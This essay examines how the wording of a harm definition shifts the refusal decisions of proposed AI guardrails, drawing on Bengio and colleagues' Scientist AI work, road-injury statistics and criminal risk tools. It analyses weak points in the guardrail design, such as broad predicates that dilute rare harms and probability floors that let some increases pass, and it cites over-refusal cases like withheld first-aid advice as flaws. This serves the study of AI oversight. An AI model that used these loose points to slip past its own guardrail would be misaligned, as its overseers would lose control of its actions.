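# How the Wording of a Harm Definition Changes an AI's Estimate of the Probability of Harm

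## How a written definition of harm enters a refusal decision

In some proposed safeguards for AI systems, a separate component checks each answer or action before it reaches the user or takes effect. The component estimates the probability that a particular harm will follow, and blocks the answer or action if the estimate is too high. Someone has to define that harm in writing. In proposals by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, designers can do this in ordinary language, with a sentence such as "someone is injured". The wording then affects which answers are blocked.

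Suppose a person asks an assistant how to use a chainsaw to cut down a dead tree next to a house. In this example, whose figures are invented, the assistant estimates a 4 percent chance that someone is injured and a 0.5 percent chance that someone is seriously injured. With a limit of 1 percent, it refuses if the rule reads "injured" and answers if the rule reads "seriously injured", even though the request and everything the system has learned about chainsaws are the same. The two estimates should differ because a gashed shin, for example, is an injury but not a serious one, and an estimate of 4 percent for both would be suspicious.

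The *harm predicate* is the sentence that states the harmful event. The *predictor* is the AI system that estimates the probability of a stated event in a stated context. The *guardrail* is the component that releases or withholds an answer or action based on this probability, and the *refusal threshold* is the probability at which it withholds, here 1 percent.

### The numbers

A *probability* of 0.04 means that about 4 of every 100 requests just like this one should end with somebody hurt. The *base rate* is how often the event occurs in a relevant population. If 30 in every 1,000 amateurs who cut down a tree this way hurt themselves, the base rate is 3 percent. A sensible estimate starts there and moves with details such as the house and the dead trunk.

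*Log-odds* express a probability p as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 4 percent has log-odds of about −3.18. The scale spreads out probabilities near zero, where estimates of rare harms fall. A drop from 4 percent to 0.5 percent is as large in log-odds as a drop from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 4 percent probability happen about 4 times in 100. *Coherence* means that the estimates follow the rules of probability. Estimates of 4 percent for an injury and 5 percent for a serious injury are incoherent, because every serious injury is an injury. Anyone can check coherence from the estimates alone, but checking calibration requires a record of outcomes, and there may be hardly any for catastrophic harms.

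### From a cautious committee to Scientist AI

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a guardrail could put an upper bound on the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Harm is a yes-or-no variable, H. Each theory has a posterior probability, which is its plausibility given the data so far, and implies some probability of H for a proposed action.

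They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose three members put the chance of an injury from the tree job at 1, 2 and 9 percent. The average is 4 percent, which is far too low if the most worried member is right. The true probability cannot exceed the highest estimate, 9 percent.

Theories differ in plausibility, so the rule in the paper picks the theory with the largest product of plausibility and harm probability. Given enough independent observations from the same source, the harm probability under that theory is at least as high as under the true one. The paper also proves a version for data without this independence, which uses the highest harm probability among a set of sufficiently plausible theories. That bound holds with a chosen probability. In both cases, the true theory must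 be among the candidates and have nonzero plausibility before any data arrive.

All the committee members, though, are estimating the probability of the same H. Changing "injured" to "seriously injured" might change their estimates to 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2 percent. The average would then fall to 0.5 percent, and the cautious bound would fall from 9 percent to 1.2 percent. With a 1 percent threshold, a guardrail that uses the average would now release the answer, while one that uses the cautious bound would still narrowly refuse. Using the cautious bound allows for uncertainty about the world, but it doesn't settle which harm the committee should be estimating.

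The 2024 paper assumes that the harm has already been specified, "possibly in natural language", and leaves the posterior to handle any ambiguity in the specification. It lists as an open problem how to turn such a specification into a variable with a probability. Its experiment avoids this problem by defining harm numerically. A simulated agent chooses among ten options, and harm occurs when the reward exceeds a cutoff. The most cautious guardrail settings rejected almost every action, which kept both harm and reward low. This result illustrates the tradeoff between caution and reward, but the experiment had no written definition of harm whose wording could be varied.

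Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expanded the idea into a research plan for what they call Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would have a world model, which generates causal theories from data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. To act as a guardrail for another AI, the system would

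1. work out the plausible interpretations of a safety specification,
2. estimate the probability that the other AI's output violates at least one of them, and
3. reject the output if that probability is above a threshold.

The proposed system is meant to compute "the probabilities of events instead of the probabilities of event descriptions". An ordinary language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. "Someone is injured" is probably a likelier string than "at least one person sustains an injury", although the same accidents make both true. The proposed system would instead assign a probability to the truth of a logical statement. If this worked completely, paraphrasing a harm predicate would never change a refusal, but whether it can work is an empirical question.

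Bengio and colleagues also separate the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity, as risk analysts usually do. A guardrail that compares one probability with one threshold measures only likelihood. It can't distinguish a sprained wrist from a severed artery unless the harm predicate does, or unless the designers set up several predicates with a threshold for each. An adjective like "serious" therefore matters a lot, because it may be the only part of the design that accounts for severity.

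### Sentences as variables, and the event H

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal treatment. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced the work in July 2026. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), training never rewards the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers, auditable code separate from the predictor takes any actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that look too risky.

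The basic unit is the *statement-variable*, a true-or-false variable named by a sentence that asserts a property of the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Red is the best color" can't name one because it asserts no such property, but a sentence about which color a particular person prefers can. The design also distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X", so that a harm query concerns what will happen rather than what people would say about it.

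By this standard, "someone is seriously injured" is incomplete. Someone is seriously injured somewhere every day, so the sentence is almost certainly true whatever the assistant replies. A usable predicate must specify a person, a place and a period, or have a context that supplies them. In the 2026 design, each harm query comes with a deployment context. The short predicates in the tree example are best read as abbreviations of longer ones.

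Each sentence defines its own variable, so "someone is injured" and "at least one person sustains an injury" are different variables even though they mean the same thing. The definition of a statement-variable doesn't make their probabilities equal, so that equality has to come from what the predictor learns about meaning.

In this framework, harm is an event H that the designers specify. They can write it as a single statement or combine statements with "and", "or" and "not", as in "someone is seriously injured or someone dies". The guardrail calculates how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of H compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches the threshold.

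Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of the harm event H as normative and think humans should make it. They write that whether designers have picked the right event is "an important and very difficult normative question that we do not resolve here". They add that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that H need not be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

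That is a reasonable defence of their main claim, which is that training is unlikely to yield a predictor with hidden harmful goals. It gives little reassurance about refusals, because those happen at the guardrail. H also seems to affect somewhat more than the defence allows, because the 2026 paper also requires training to give a minimum weight to the harm queries the guardrail will use. A designer who rewrites H afterwards may therefore be asking about an event that training covered less well.

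Two of the paper's sample harms depend heavily on a word that has no stated cutoff. In one, the system takes actions that "meaningfully" reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. In the other, some number of initially healthy users suffer a "severe" mental-health harm. A third example, the concentration of resources in a single actor, refers to a specified threshold, but someone else has to supply the number.

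These harms are deliberately large. The paper's safety theorem concerns events that a predictor could bring about only through many coordinated errors, and it does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. If a predictor is making a mistake at all when it returns a slightly higher number for one paraphrase than for another, the mistake is of this uncoordinated kind, so the theorem does not protect against it.

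### Three causes of a changed estimate

A new wording may change an estimate because it names a different event. "Someone is seriously injured" is true in fewer circumstances than "someone is injured", so the estimate should fall by an amount that depends on what share of such injuries are serious. It is up to whoever chose H to decide whether the refusal should change too.

Two definitions of harm can also describe the same event in different words. "Someone is injured" and "at least one person sustains an injury" are true of exactly the same accidents, so a coherent predictor gives them the same probability. If a predictor gives 4 percent for the first and 6 percent for the second, at least one of the numbers is wrong. A difference between the probabilities given to two descriptions of the same event is called *description dependence*.

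The remaining cause is vagueness. "Seriously" has no agreed boundary, so the predicate has several *readings*, meaning precise events it could stand for. On one reading, somebody spends a night in hospital; on another, somebody ends up with a permanent disability. Suppose the probabilities of these events are 0.8 and 0.2 percent. A predictor that weights the readings equally returns 0.5 percent for the vague sentence, and one that gives more weight to the hospital reading returns something closer to 0.8 percent. Two predictors can therefore give different probabilities even if they agree on every fact about chainsaws.

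One can check whether two wordings name the same event by looking for a case, real or imagined, that makes one wording true and the other false. If people easily find such a case and agree about it, the wordings name different events. If there is no such case and the estimates still differ, the difference comes from how the event is described. If people find a case but disagree about whether it counts, at least one of the wordings is vague.

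A single edit to a definition can have three effects at once. Replacing "a crime occurs" with "a violent crime occurs" changes the event, since fraud no longer counts. It also adds a vague word, since people will disagree about whether snatching a handbag is violent. And it might shift the estimate simply because "violent" brings more vivid examples to mind, which would be description dependence. These effects should be separated because they need different remedies. A different event requires a policy decision, description dependence requires a better predictor, and vagueness requires a sharper definition or an explicit way of handling the possible readings.

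Nobody can run these comparisons on the predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe, because their paper offers a formal argument and a list of requirements, not a finished system. The paper states what the step that converts raw text into statements must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor will understand sentences as their writers intended, and they say any concrete implementation should test this assumption. They also accept that the predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution in practice, so full coherence is an ideal to approach. LawZero likewise calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

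The available evidence therefore comes from existing language models and from people, whose responses to wording psychologists have studied for decades. The language-model results bear quite directly on the near-term version of the plan, since the 2025 paper proposes to build early guardrails by adapting such models. They are weaker evidence about the full predictor, which does not start from a pretrained language model in the 2026 design.

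## When a narrower word names a different event

In the chainsaw example, the estimate rightly fell from 4 percent to 0.5 percent when "injured" became "seriously injured". Anyone looking for unwanted effects of wording needs to know how much the estimate should change just because the event is different.

### The containment rule

Every accident that causes a serious injury also causes an injury. The first event is *nested* in the second, meaning that it can't occur without the second. The *containment rule* is that a nested event is never more probable than the event that contains it.

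To see why, split the accidents that injure someone into those with at least one serious injury and those with only minor ones. No accident belongs to both groups, so their probabilities add up:

P(injury) = P(serious injury) + P(injury, but none serious)

The last term can't be negative, so P(serious injury) can't exceed P(injury). People and language models often break this rule, as later sections describe.

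The rule sets a ceiling on the narrower estimate. How far below the ceiling it should lie depends on the *severity share*, which is the probability that the narrower harm occurs, given that the broader one does. By the definition of conditional probability, this is P(injury and serious injury) divided by P(injury). Since every serious injury is an injury, the numerator is simply P(serious injury), and rearranging gives

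P(serious injury) = P(injury) × severity share

In the invented chainsaw example, the severity share is 0.5/4, or one in eight. When a harm is rare, multiplying its probability by a given severity share lowers the log-odds by nearly the same amount however rare it is. Here the drop is about 2.1, close to the natural logarithm of 8, and it would be nearly the same if the injury estimate were 0.04 percent instead of 4 percent.

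An extra word doesn't always narrow an event. An attempted murder is usually not a murder, and a "possible injury" may turn out to be no injury. Negation reverses the effect of a narrowing word, so "nobody is seriously injured" is at least as probable as "nobody is injured", because it is also true when people have only minor injuries. The containment rule also requires both definitions to cover the same people, place and period. A serious injury at some point this year may well be more probable than any injury this afternoon, so a designer who changes the adjective and the deadline in one edit can't use the rule to check the result.

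### Injury and serious injury on British roads

British police have graded road injuries by severity for decades, so road accidents are a good source for a real severity share. TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports the government's final 2025 figures for Great Britain. Of 127,883 casualties, 29,918 were killed or seriously injured, a severity share of about 23 percent. If a predictor gives a 4 percent chance that somebody is hurt in an average road accident of the kind police record, it should give about 0.9 percent for a death or serious injury.

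The words "killed or" matter here because British statisticians put each casualty in exactly one category. The 28,380 people the road safety charity Brake lists as seriously injured therefore don't include the 1,538 who died. If a designer copied the official meaning of "seriously injured" into a harm predicate, a crash whose only victim died wouldn't satisfy it unless the designer added "or someone dies".

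The 23 percent is also a share of casualties rather than accidents, and "someone is seriously injured" is true of an accident if even one person in it is badly hurt. Suppose a crash injures two people and each has a 23 percent chance of a serious injury. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one serious injury is 1 − 0.77², or about 41 percent. In practice a violent crash tends to hurt everyone badly, so the right figure probably lies between 23 and 41 percent.

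The share also varies a lot with who is hurt. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* factsheet on injury severity in 2023 covers 74,157 casualties in 27 police force areas. It has a separate "very serious" category that includes broken necks, internal injuries and severe head injuries with loss of consciousness. The severity shares below are sums of the factsheet's percentages and may be off by a few tenths of a point because of rounding.

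| Casualties in 2023 | Serious injury or death | Very serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 17.2% | 4.3% |
| Pedal cyclists | 30.0% | 5.3% |
| Pedestrians | 34.4% | 7.2% |
| Motorcyclists | 46.8% | 10.3% |
| All casualties | 23.7% | 5.4% |

An injury estimate of 4 percent would become about 0.7 percent for a car occupant and 1.9 percent for a motorcyclist. Multiplying every injury estimate by the overall share of 23.7 percent would give a result more than a third too high for the car occupant and half the correct figure for the motorcyclist.

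Part of the reason is that whiplash or neck pain is the worst injury for 35 percent of injured car occupants, compared with about 5 percent of injured cyclists. These cases count as injuries but not as serious injuries. The gap between the groups also depends on whether the wording is "serious" or "very serious." An injured cyclist is about 75 percent more likely than an injured car occupant to have a serious or fatal injury, but only about 25 percent more likely to have a very serious or fatal one, because a large share of cyclists' serious injuries are things like broken arms.

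The details of the accident matter too. In the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) factsheet on motorcyclists, which covers 2020 to 2024, 53 percent of those hurt in crashes with no other vehicle were killed or seriously injured, compared with 30 percent in crashes with one car. A rider who falls off alone and gets a few bruises has little reason to call the police, so the recorded solo crashes are probably more severe than solo crashes in general. The figures therefore don't show that hitting a car is safer.

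The share also varies by place, even for the same phrase and the same kind of vehicle. In 2023, the motorcyclist share was 47 percent in the 27 force areas but 34 percent in Great Britain as a whole. London, which the 27-force figures leave out, may explain some of the difference. Transport Scotland's *Casualties by mode of transport* lists 336 serious injuries and 34 deaths among 581 motorcycle casualties in Scotland in 2025, a share of 64 percent.

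So the severity share has to come from the context of the request. If somebody asks an assistant how to remove the speed limiter from an electric scooter, the relevant share is that for scooter accidents. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* (2025) put it at 34 percent in the year to June 2025. That figure counts everyone hurt in those collisions, and riders with the limiter removed may well fare worse than average.

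### When the count changes and the phrase does not

British road statistics also include a case where the wording stayed the same but the event it described changed. Police officers used to decide whether an injury was serious or slight, using an agreed definition and a good deal of judgement. In most forces, officers now record the casualty's injuries from a fixed list, and software assigns the casualty the severity of the worst one. A broken hand or a deep cut counts as serious, while whiplash, sprains, bruises, shallow cuts and shock count as slight.

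According to the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain*, 33 forces had made the change by the end of 2024. An early analysis suggested that the two main list-based systems had raised the national total of serious injuries by 5 to 15 percent. Only some forces had switched by then, so the rise within those forces must have been larger on average. The added injuries reflected a change in recording rather than more dangerous roads. Some casualties whom an officer would have called slight, perhaps people with a broken finger, were now recorded as serious.

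Under the new system, recorded serious injuries rose markedly in London but stayed fairly stable in Durham. Durham's police told the Department for Transport that they had few enough casualties to check each grading carefully, and that their old system was already close to the new one. Officers in different places had apparently been applying the same official definition differently, and this was hard to see until the list replaced their judgement.

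The list did not permanently settle which injuries counted as serious. Until 2020, the most widely used system also considered whether the casualty had been admitted to hospital. The department then dropped that criterion and regraded older cases to match, which lowered its adjusted count of serious injuries by 2 to 3 percent.

To compare years and regions, government statisticians estimate the probability that each casualty graded under the old method would have counted as serious under the list. They use these probabilities to adjust the published counts, and revise the estimates as more data come in. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gave 27,865 serious injuries for 2024. The following summer, Bodyshop Magazine's *Killed or seriously injured casualties on UK roads rise* (2026) gave 27,262 for the same year. The number of deaths,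 which doesn't depend on severity grading, was 1,602 both times.

That revision changes how large the increase in 2025 appears. Deaths and serious injuries rose by 4 percent from the revised 2024 total. The trade magazine Highways used the unrevised 2024 total and reported a rise of 1.5 percent.

"Seriously injured" doesn't define an event until somebody specifies how to decide which injuries qualify. A model trained on both kinds of British record would learn a blend of two events with the same name. The error would be modest compared with the effect of narrowing the wording. Adding 5 to 15 percent to a small probability raises its log-odds by about 0.05 to 0.14, while going from "injured" to "killed or seriously injured" lowers them by about 1.5. Still, a designer who trains a predictor on one kind of record and tests it on the other could easily mistake the difference for poor calibration.

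### Crime and violent crime

American courts have used tools that estimate the risk of crime and of violent crime separately, so their records show the effect of adding the word "violent". COMPAS, made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's questionnaire answers to produce several scores, including one for recidivism (any new offence) and one for violent recidivism.

The news organisation ProPublica tested both scores on defendants in Broward County, Florida, by comparing the predictions with what happened over the next two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The broad definition of recidivism included misdemeanors as well as serious crimes. The definition of violent recidivism used the FBI's category of violent crime, which consists of murder and manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Of the people flagged as likely to reoffend,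 61 percent did so, while 20 percent of those flagged as likely to reoffend violently committed one of these violent crimes.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that made these results famous, called the score "remarkably unreliable in forecasting violent crime". But much of the gap between the 20 percent and the 61 percent would exist for any predictor, however good. Violent offences are a subset of all offences, so for any given group of defendants the violent percentage has to be lower.

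A fairer comparison divides each figure by its base rate. In the Broward data, about 45 percent of defendants had a new recorded offence within two years, and about 11 percent had a violent one. People flagged by the general score reoffended about 1.4 times as often as the average defendant, and people flagged by the violence score reoffended violently about 1.7 times as often. By this measure, the violence score was, if anything, more informative. The economist Matias Barenstein later found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whose two years were not yet up but dropped comparable people who had not reoffended. This error inflated the broader base rate, which is about 36 percent when corrected.

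ProPublica's complaint still matters to a judge. Four out of five people with the violence flag had no new violent offence on record, so anyone who reads "high risk of violence" as "will probably be violent" will be wrong most of the time. The same risk label can correspond to a probability of 61 percent under one definition and 20 percent under another.

The base rates give a severity share of roughly a quarter for Broward County defendants as a whole, although ProPublica's samples for the two outcomes were not quite identical. Dividing 20 by 61 gives about a third, but that is not the severity share, because the 20 percent describes people flagged by the violence score and the 61 percent describes people flagged by the general score.

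Most of the public argument was about race. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that the company's scales were biased. It appealed to predictive parity, which means that people with the same label reoffend at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings can be true if the groups have different recorded base rates. Those base rates depend on what counts as reoffending, so a new definition can change how a tool's results compare across groups as well as its overall accuracy.

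The Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, uses a defendant's age, current charge and record to predict what will happen before the case ends. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of any new arrest, and a separate yes-or-no flag for the narrower event of a new violent arrest. Each has its own points system. A violent current charge adds two of the four points needed to trigger the flag, but adds nothing to the general score. A past jail or prison sentence counts towards the general score but not towards the flag.

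A 20-year-old with another case pending and no convictions gets a general score of 4 if the police arrest him for shoplifting, and one point towards the violence flag for the pending case. If they arrest him for assault instead, his general score is still 4, but he has four points towards the flag, which is enough to trigger it. The violent charge adds two points, and being that young with a violent charge adds another. The designers evidently didn't think they could get the risk of violent arrest by multiplying the general risk by a constant. Two people with the same chance of any arrest can differ greatly in what they are likely to be arrested for.

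The containment rule also doesn't apply between the two tools' forecasts, because they cover different periods. COMPAS was tested over two years, while the Public Safety Assessment covers the time until the case ends, which may be a few months. A violent offence within two years can therefore be more probable than any arrest before trial.

### Events that overlap without nesting

Changing a harm predicate from "someone is injured" to "a violent crime occurs" removes some events and adds others, because the two categories only partly overlap. A stabbing counts under both. The change removes a cyclist's injury from skidding on ice, which involves no crime, and adds a robbery in which someone takes a wallet at gunpoint without injuring anyone.

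The containment rule doesn't say which of these predicates should get the higher estimate. It applies only to their combinations. The probability of an injury *and* a violent crime can't exceed the probability of either alone, and the probability of an injury *or* a violent crime can't be lower than that of either alone. To get the exact figure for "or", add the two probabilities and subtract the overlap:

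P(injury or violent crime) = P(injury) + P(violent crime) − P(both)

Suppose a request carries a 4 percent chance of injury, a 1 percent chance of violent crime and a 0.6 percent chance of both. Changing the predicate from "injury" to "violent crime" lowers the estimate from 4 to 1 percent, but 0.4 percentage points of that 1 percent come from crimes without injury, such as some robberies and threats. The old rule didn't cover these, so the new one isn't simply a more lenient version of it. For a request about how to intimidate a witness without touching him, the new predicate could easily get the higher estimate.

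Two definitions of "violent crime" may overlap without either containing the other. A punch that leaves a bruise is normally a simple assault, which falls outside the FBI category that ProPublica used. The Public Safety Assessment defines a violent offence as one in which a person causes or tries to cause physical injury by force, and local officials list the offences in their own law that qualify. This definition seems to include the punch. An armed robbery in which the robber never means to hurt anyone is violent under the FBI category, but whether it counts under the Assessment's definition depends on the local list. Moving a "violent crime" estimate from one of these settings to the other would therefore change the event being estimated, even though the term stays the same.

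### Arrests in place of crimes

Nobody has a full record of crimes. ProPublica counted people charged with new offences, which it said was the benchmark the makers of COMPAS used. The Public Safety Assessment predicts arrests. An arrest is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the event of interest. Arrest records omit crimes that the police never solve or never hear of, and they include arrests of innocent people.

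The containment rule still works among proxies. Every arrest for a violent crime is an arrest, so an arrest for a violent crime can't be more probable than an arrest of any kind. But the rule doesn't apply between the proxy and the crime itself. Some arrests are wrongful, so "he is arrested for a violent crime" is not nested inside "he commits a violent crime", and a predictor could coherently give either one the higher probability.

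A proxy can also distort the severity share. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, let *s* be the true share of crimes that are violent, *v* the chance that a violent crime leads to an arrest and *o* the chance that any other crime does. The share of arrests that are for violence is then

*sv* / (*sv* + (1 − *s*)*o*)

If 10 percent of crimes are violent, and half of violent crimes but a fifth of other crimes lead to an arrest, about 22 percent of arrests will be for violent crimes. A model trained on arrest records would learn a violent share more than twice the true share among crimes. The shares match only if the police are equally likely to make an arrest for both kinds of crime.

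The British road figures have the same weakness. Police records miss very few deaths, if any, but the Department for Transport warns that a considerable proportion of non-fatal casualties are never reported to the police, and that slight injuries are especially likely to go unreported. If, for illustration, the police recorded every serious injury and half of the slight ones, the true severity share for 2025 would be about 13 percent, not 23. The 23 percent figure is therefore sound for injuries in police records, but probably too high for all road injuries.

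Whoever writes the harm predicate has to choose between wordings that each have a drawback. "The police record a serious injury" is easy to check afterwards, but an assistant could satisfy a rule based on it by helping people avoid the police. "Someone is seriously injured" is what the designers care about, but they may never learn how often it happened. Bengio and colleagues' design distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X", which at least stops a predictor from treating the record and the injury as the same event. The predictor would still have to estimate how many injuries go unrecorded, which it can't do from police data alone.

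## What a change of definition does to a refusal threshold

Once designers have chosen a harm event, the guardrail still needs a rule for turning the event's probability into a decision. Bengio and his collaborators have proposed two. For the same answer and the same predictor, replacing "injured" with "seriously injured" can make one rule more lenient and the other stricter.

### The absolute rule and the relative rule

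The *absolute rule* withholds an answer if the probability of harm after its release reaches a fixed threshold. The chainsaw example used this rule, with a threshold of 1 percent. The guardrails that Bengio and colleagues simulated in 2024 also follow it, except that they release an answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold. The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues uses a similar rule.

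The absolute rule doesn't account for what would happen without the answer. Suppose a man with chest pain asks what to do until the ambulance arrives, and good advice would cut his chance of dying from 10 to 8 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, an AI following the rule would withhold the advice, because his chance of dying would still be 8 percent.

The *relative rule* is the one from the 2026 design, which looks at how much an answer would raise the log-odds of harm. In symbols, it withholds the answer if

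logit P(H | c, do(q)) − logit P(H | c, do(no prediction)) ≥ α

where

- logit is shorthand for log-odds,
- P is the predictor's estimate and H is the harm event,
- c is the context in which somebody is using the system,
- q is the answer, which in this design is itself a probability, such as 0.02,
- "do" means that the estimate is for what would happen if something set the system's output to q, or to no prediction at all, and
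- α (alpha) is the refusal threshold, measured in log-odds.

The "do" matters because a cautious system's decision to release an answer is some evidence that the situation was safe, and that evidence shouldn't count in the answer's favour. An α of 0.5 means multiplying the odds of harm by about 1.65. The chest-pain advice passes easily because it lowers the odds.

### One answer, opposite decisions

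A homeowner is about to clean his gutters from a ladder. He asks how likely he is to crack a tile if he works from the roof instead, and the system estimates 2 percent. The estimate is harmless in itself, but he may well go up on the roof because of it. Suppose that telling him raises his probability of injury from 0.010 to 0.012, and of serious or fatal injury from 0.001 to 0.002.

| Harm predicate | Probability if withheld | Probability if released | Absolute rule, threshold 0.005 | Rise in log-odds | Relative rule, α = 0.5 |
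|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is injured | 0.010 | 0.012 | Withholds | 0.18 | Releases |
| He is seriously injured | 0.001 | 0.002 | Releases | 0.69 | Withholds |

When harm is defined as being "injured", the absolute rule blocks the answer because his risk is over 0.5 percent. His risk was already that high before he asked, so the rule would block the answer even if the answer had no effect on him. The doubling of his serious-injury risk triggers the relative rule, but the increase of a fifth in his overall injury risk is too small to trigger it.

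### Why a broader word can be more lenient

Under the absolute rule, if the estimates are coherent and the threshold stays the same, an AI using a broader definition of harm will refuse every request it would refuse under a narrower one, and may refuse more. This is because, by the containment rule, the broader estimate is at least as high as the narrower one, so it reaches the threshold whenever the narrower one does. A designer who worries about leaving something out can choose the broader definition and accept more refusals.

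The coherence condition matters for the 2024 paper's method for independent data. Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm under that theory, and choose the theory with the highest product as the cautious one. A new definition of harm can therefore change which theory they choose.

Suppose a theory with a plausibility of 90 percent puts the probability of injury at 2 percent and of serious injury at 0.01 percent, while a rival with a plausibility of 10 percent puts them at 6 and 4 percent. The guardrail uses the estimate from the theory with the larger product of plausibility and probability of harm. For "injury", that is the favoured theory's 2 percent, and for "serious injury", it is the rival's 4 percent. With a threshold of 3 percent, the guardrail blocks the action under the narrower definition but not under the broader one, even though both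 theories give serious injury a lower probability than injury.

The discrepancy should usually fade as data accumulate and one theory comes to dominate. The paper's other method, for data that are not independent, avoids the problem because it selects theories by plausibility alone.

Under the relative rule, a broader predicate can be more lenient even when every estimate is coherent. For a rare harm, the rise in log-odds is close to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The ratio for a broad harm is a weighted average of the ratios for its parts. Serious injuries make up a tenth of the homeowner's original injury risk, and their probability doubles. The other nine-tenths grow by a factor of only about 1.11, so the overall ratio is

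0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1.2

Counting the minor injuries he was risking anyway makes the increase in serious ones look much smaller. If his risk of minor injuries stayed the same, his risk of a serious injury would have to grow more than sevenfold before the rule for "injury" withheld the answer. But the rule for "injury" can also be stricter than the rule for "serious injury", because only the first would block an answer that doubled his risk of minor injuries, such as grazed knuckles, and did nothing else.

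The same thing happens when designers join several harms with "or", as the 2026 design allows. "He is injured or he is seriously injured" is the same event as "he is injured", so adding the serious cases has no effect. Adding a rare catastrophe to a common accident has very little effect, because the accident accounts for most of the background probability. To make the relative rule respond to a doubling of the rare harm's probability, designers would have to test that harm separately.

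A predicate that covers more people also raises the background probability. Suppose an average of five residents of a town hurt themselves cleaning gutters each year, independently of one another. The predicate "a resident of this town is injured cleaning gutters this year" then has a probability of about 99.3 percent, so the absolute rule withholds every answer, including recipes. The relative rule withholds almost nothing, because the homeowner's extra risk of 0.002 raises the log-odds by only about 0.002, compared with 0.18 when the predicate covered only him.

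The length of time a definition covers also matters, because a limit of 10 percent per step allows much more risk than a limit of 10 percent per episode. In the 2024 simulation, Bengio and colleagues defined harm as an explosion at a single step, in episodes of up to 25 steps. With a threshold of 0.1, even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions. They calculate that an agent taking a 10 percent risk at every step would have about a 93 percent chance of exploding during the episode.

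A rule could instead use the increase in percentage points, which is 0.2 for the homeowner's injury and 0.1 for his serious injury. A constant background of minor injuries wouldn't hide the increase under this rule. But the rule would barely respond to rare harms, since a tenfold increase from 0.001 percent adds only 0.009 percentage points. The relative rule has trouble when harm is already likely. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 50 to 60 percent increases the log-odds by only 0.41, so it passes with α = 0.5 despite adding ten percentage points of risk.

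### When the choice of word nearly cancels

The choice between "injury" and "serious injury" makes almost no difference under the relative rule if both harms are rare and the same share of injuries is serious whether or not the system answers. Switching to "serious injury" then reduces both probabilities in the comparison by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

Suppose an answer about chainsaws raises the probability of an injury from 2 to 4 percent, and one injury in eight is serious with or without the answer. The log-odds rise by 0.71 for an injury and by 0.70 for a serious injury, so nearly any threshold α on that rise leads to the same decision under both definitions. The absolute rule uses the probabilities themselves, which still differ by a factor of eight (4 percent for an injury and 0.5 percent for a serious one).

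The cancellation fails for common events. If the answer raised the probability of an injury from 50 to 80 percent, and one in eight injuries was still serious, the log-odds would rise by 1.39 for an injury and 0.51 for a serious injury. With α = 1, the guardrail would withhold the answer under the broader predicate and release it under the narrower one.

It also fails when the answer changes the severity share. For rare harms, the rise in log-odds for the narrower event is then approximately

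rise for the broader event + ln(share if released / share if withheld)

In the gutter example, the share rises from a tenth to a sixth, which adds 0.51 to the 0.18 for "injury", giving 0.69 for "serious injury".

In the British road figures for 2023, the severity share was 17.2 percent for car occupants and 46.8 percent for motorcyclists. If an answer persuaded someone to commute by motorcycle instead of by car, and those shares applied to them, this extra term would be about 1.0, twice the α in the gutter example. The severity share may stay roughly constant when advice changes how often people do something, but it often changes when advice affects how they do it.

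### A floor under small probabilities

Log-odds have no lower limit, which makes the relative rule very sensitive to changes in tiny probabilities. Going from one in a billion to one in ten million raises the log-odds by 4.6, although a predictor probably can't tell such numbers apart reliably. The 2026 design *clips* harm probabilities before taking their log-odds, which means it treats any estimate below a floor, ε (epsilon), as ε. Changes entirely below the floor therefore can't cause a refusal.

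Clipping also removes some large relative increases. Suppose the gutter answer raises the homeowner's probability of death from 0.00001 to 0.0001. Without clipping, the log-odds rise by 2.30, and the AI withholds the answer under the rule. With clipping at ε = 0.001, both probabilities become 0.001, so the log-odds don't rise.

The floor in effect adds an absolute threshold to the relative rule. With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.5, the guardrail can withhold an answer only if the probability of harm after release is at least about 0.00165. In the gutter example, it withholds the answer if the predicate is "serious injury". It releases the answer for "injury", because the increase is small compared with the risk of minor injury, and for "death", because the increase is below the floor.

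A probability of 0.0001 may be tolerable for one man on a roof, but the 2026 design is mainly meant for much larger harms. For an event that would kill 10,000 people, the same increase from 0.00001 to 0.0001 adds 0.9 expected deaths. A floor chosen for household accidents would be far too high there. Lowering it makes sense only if the predictor can estimate such small probabilities well, which is hard to show for events that have never happened.

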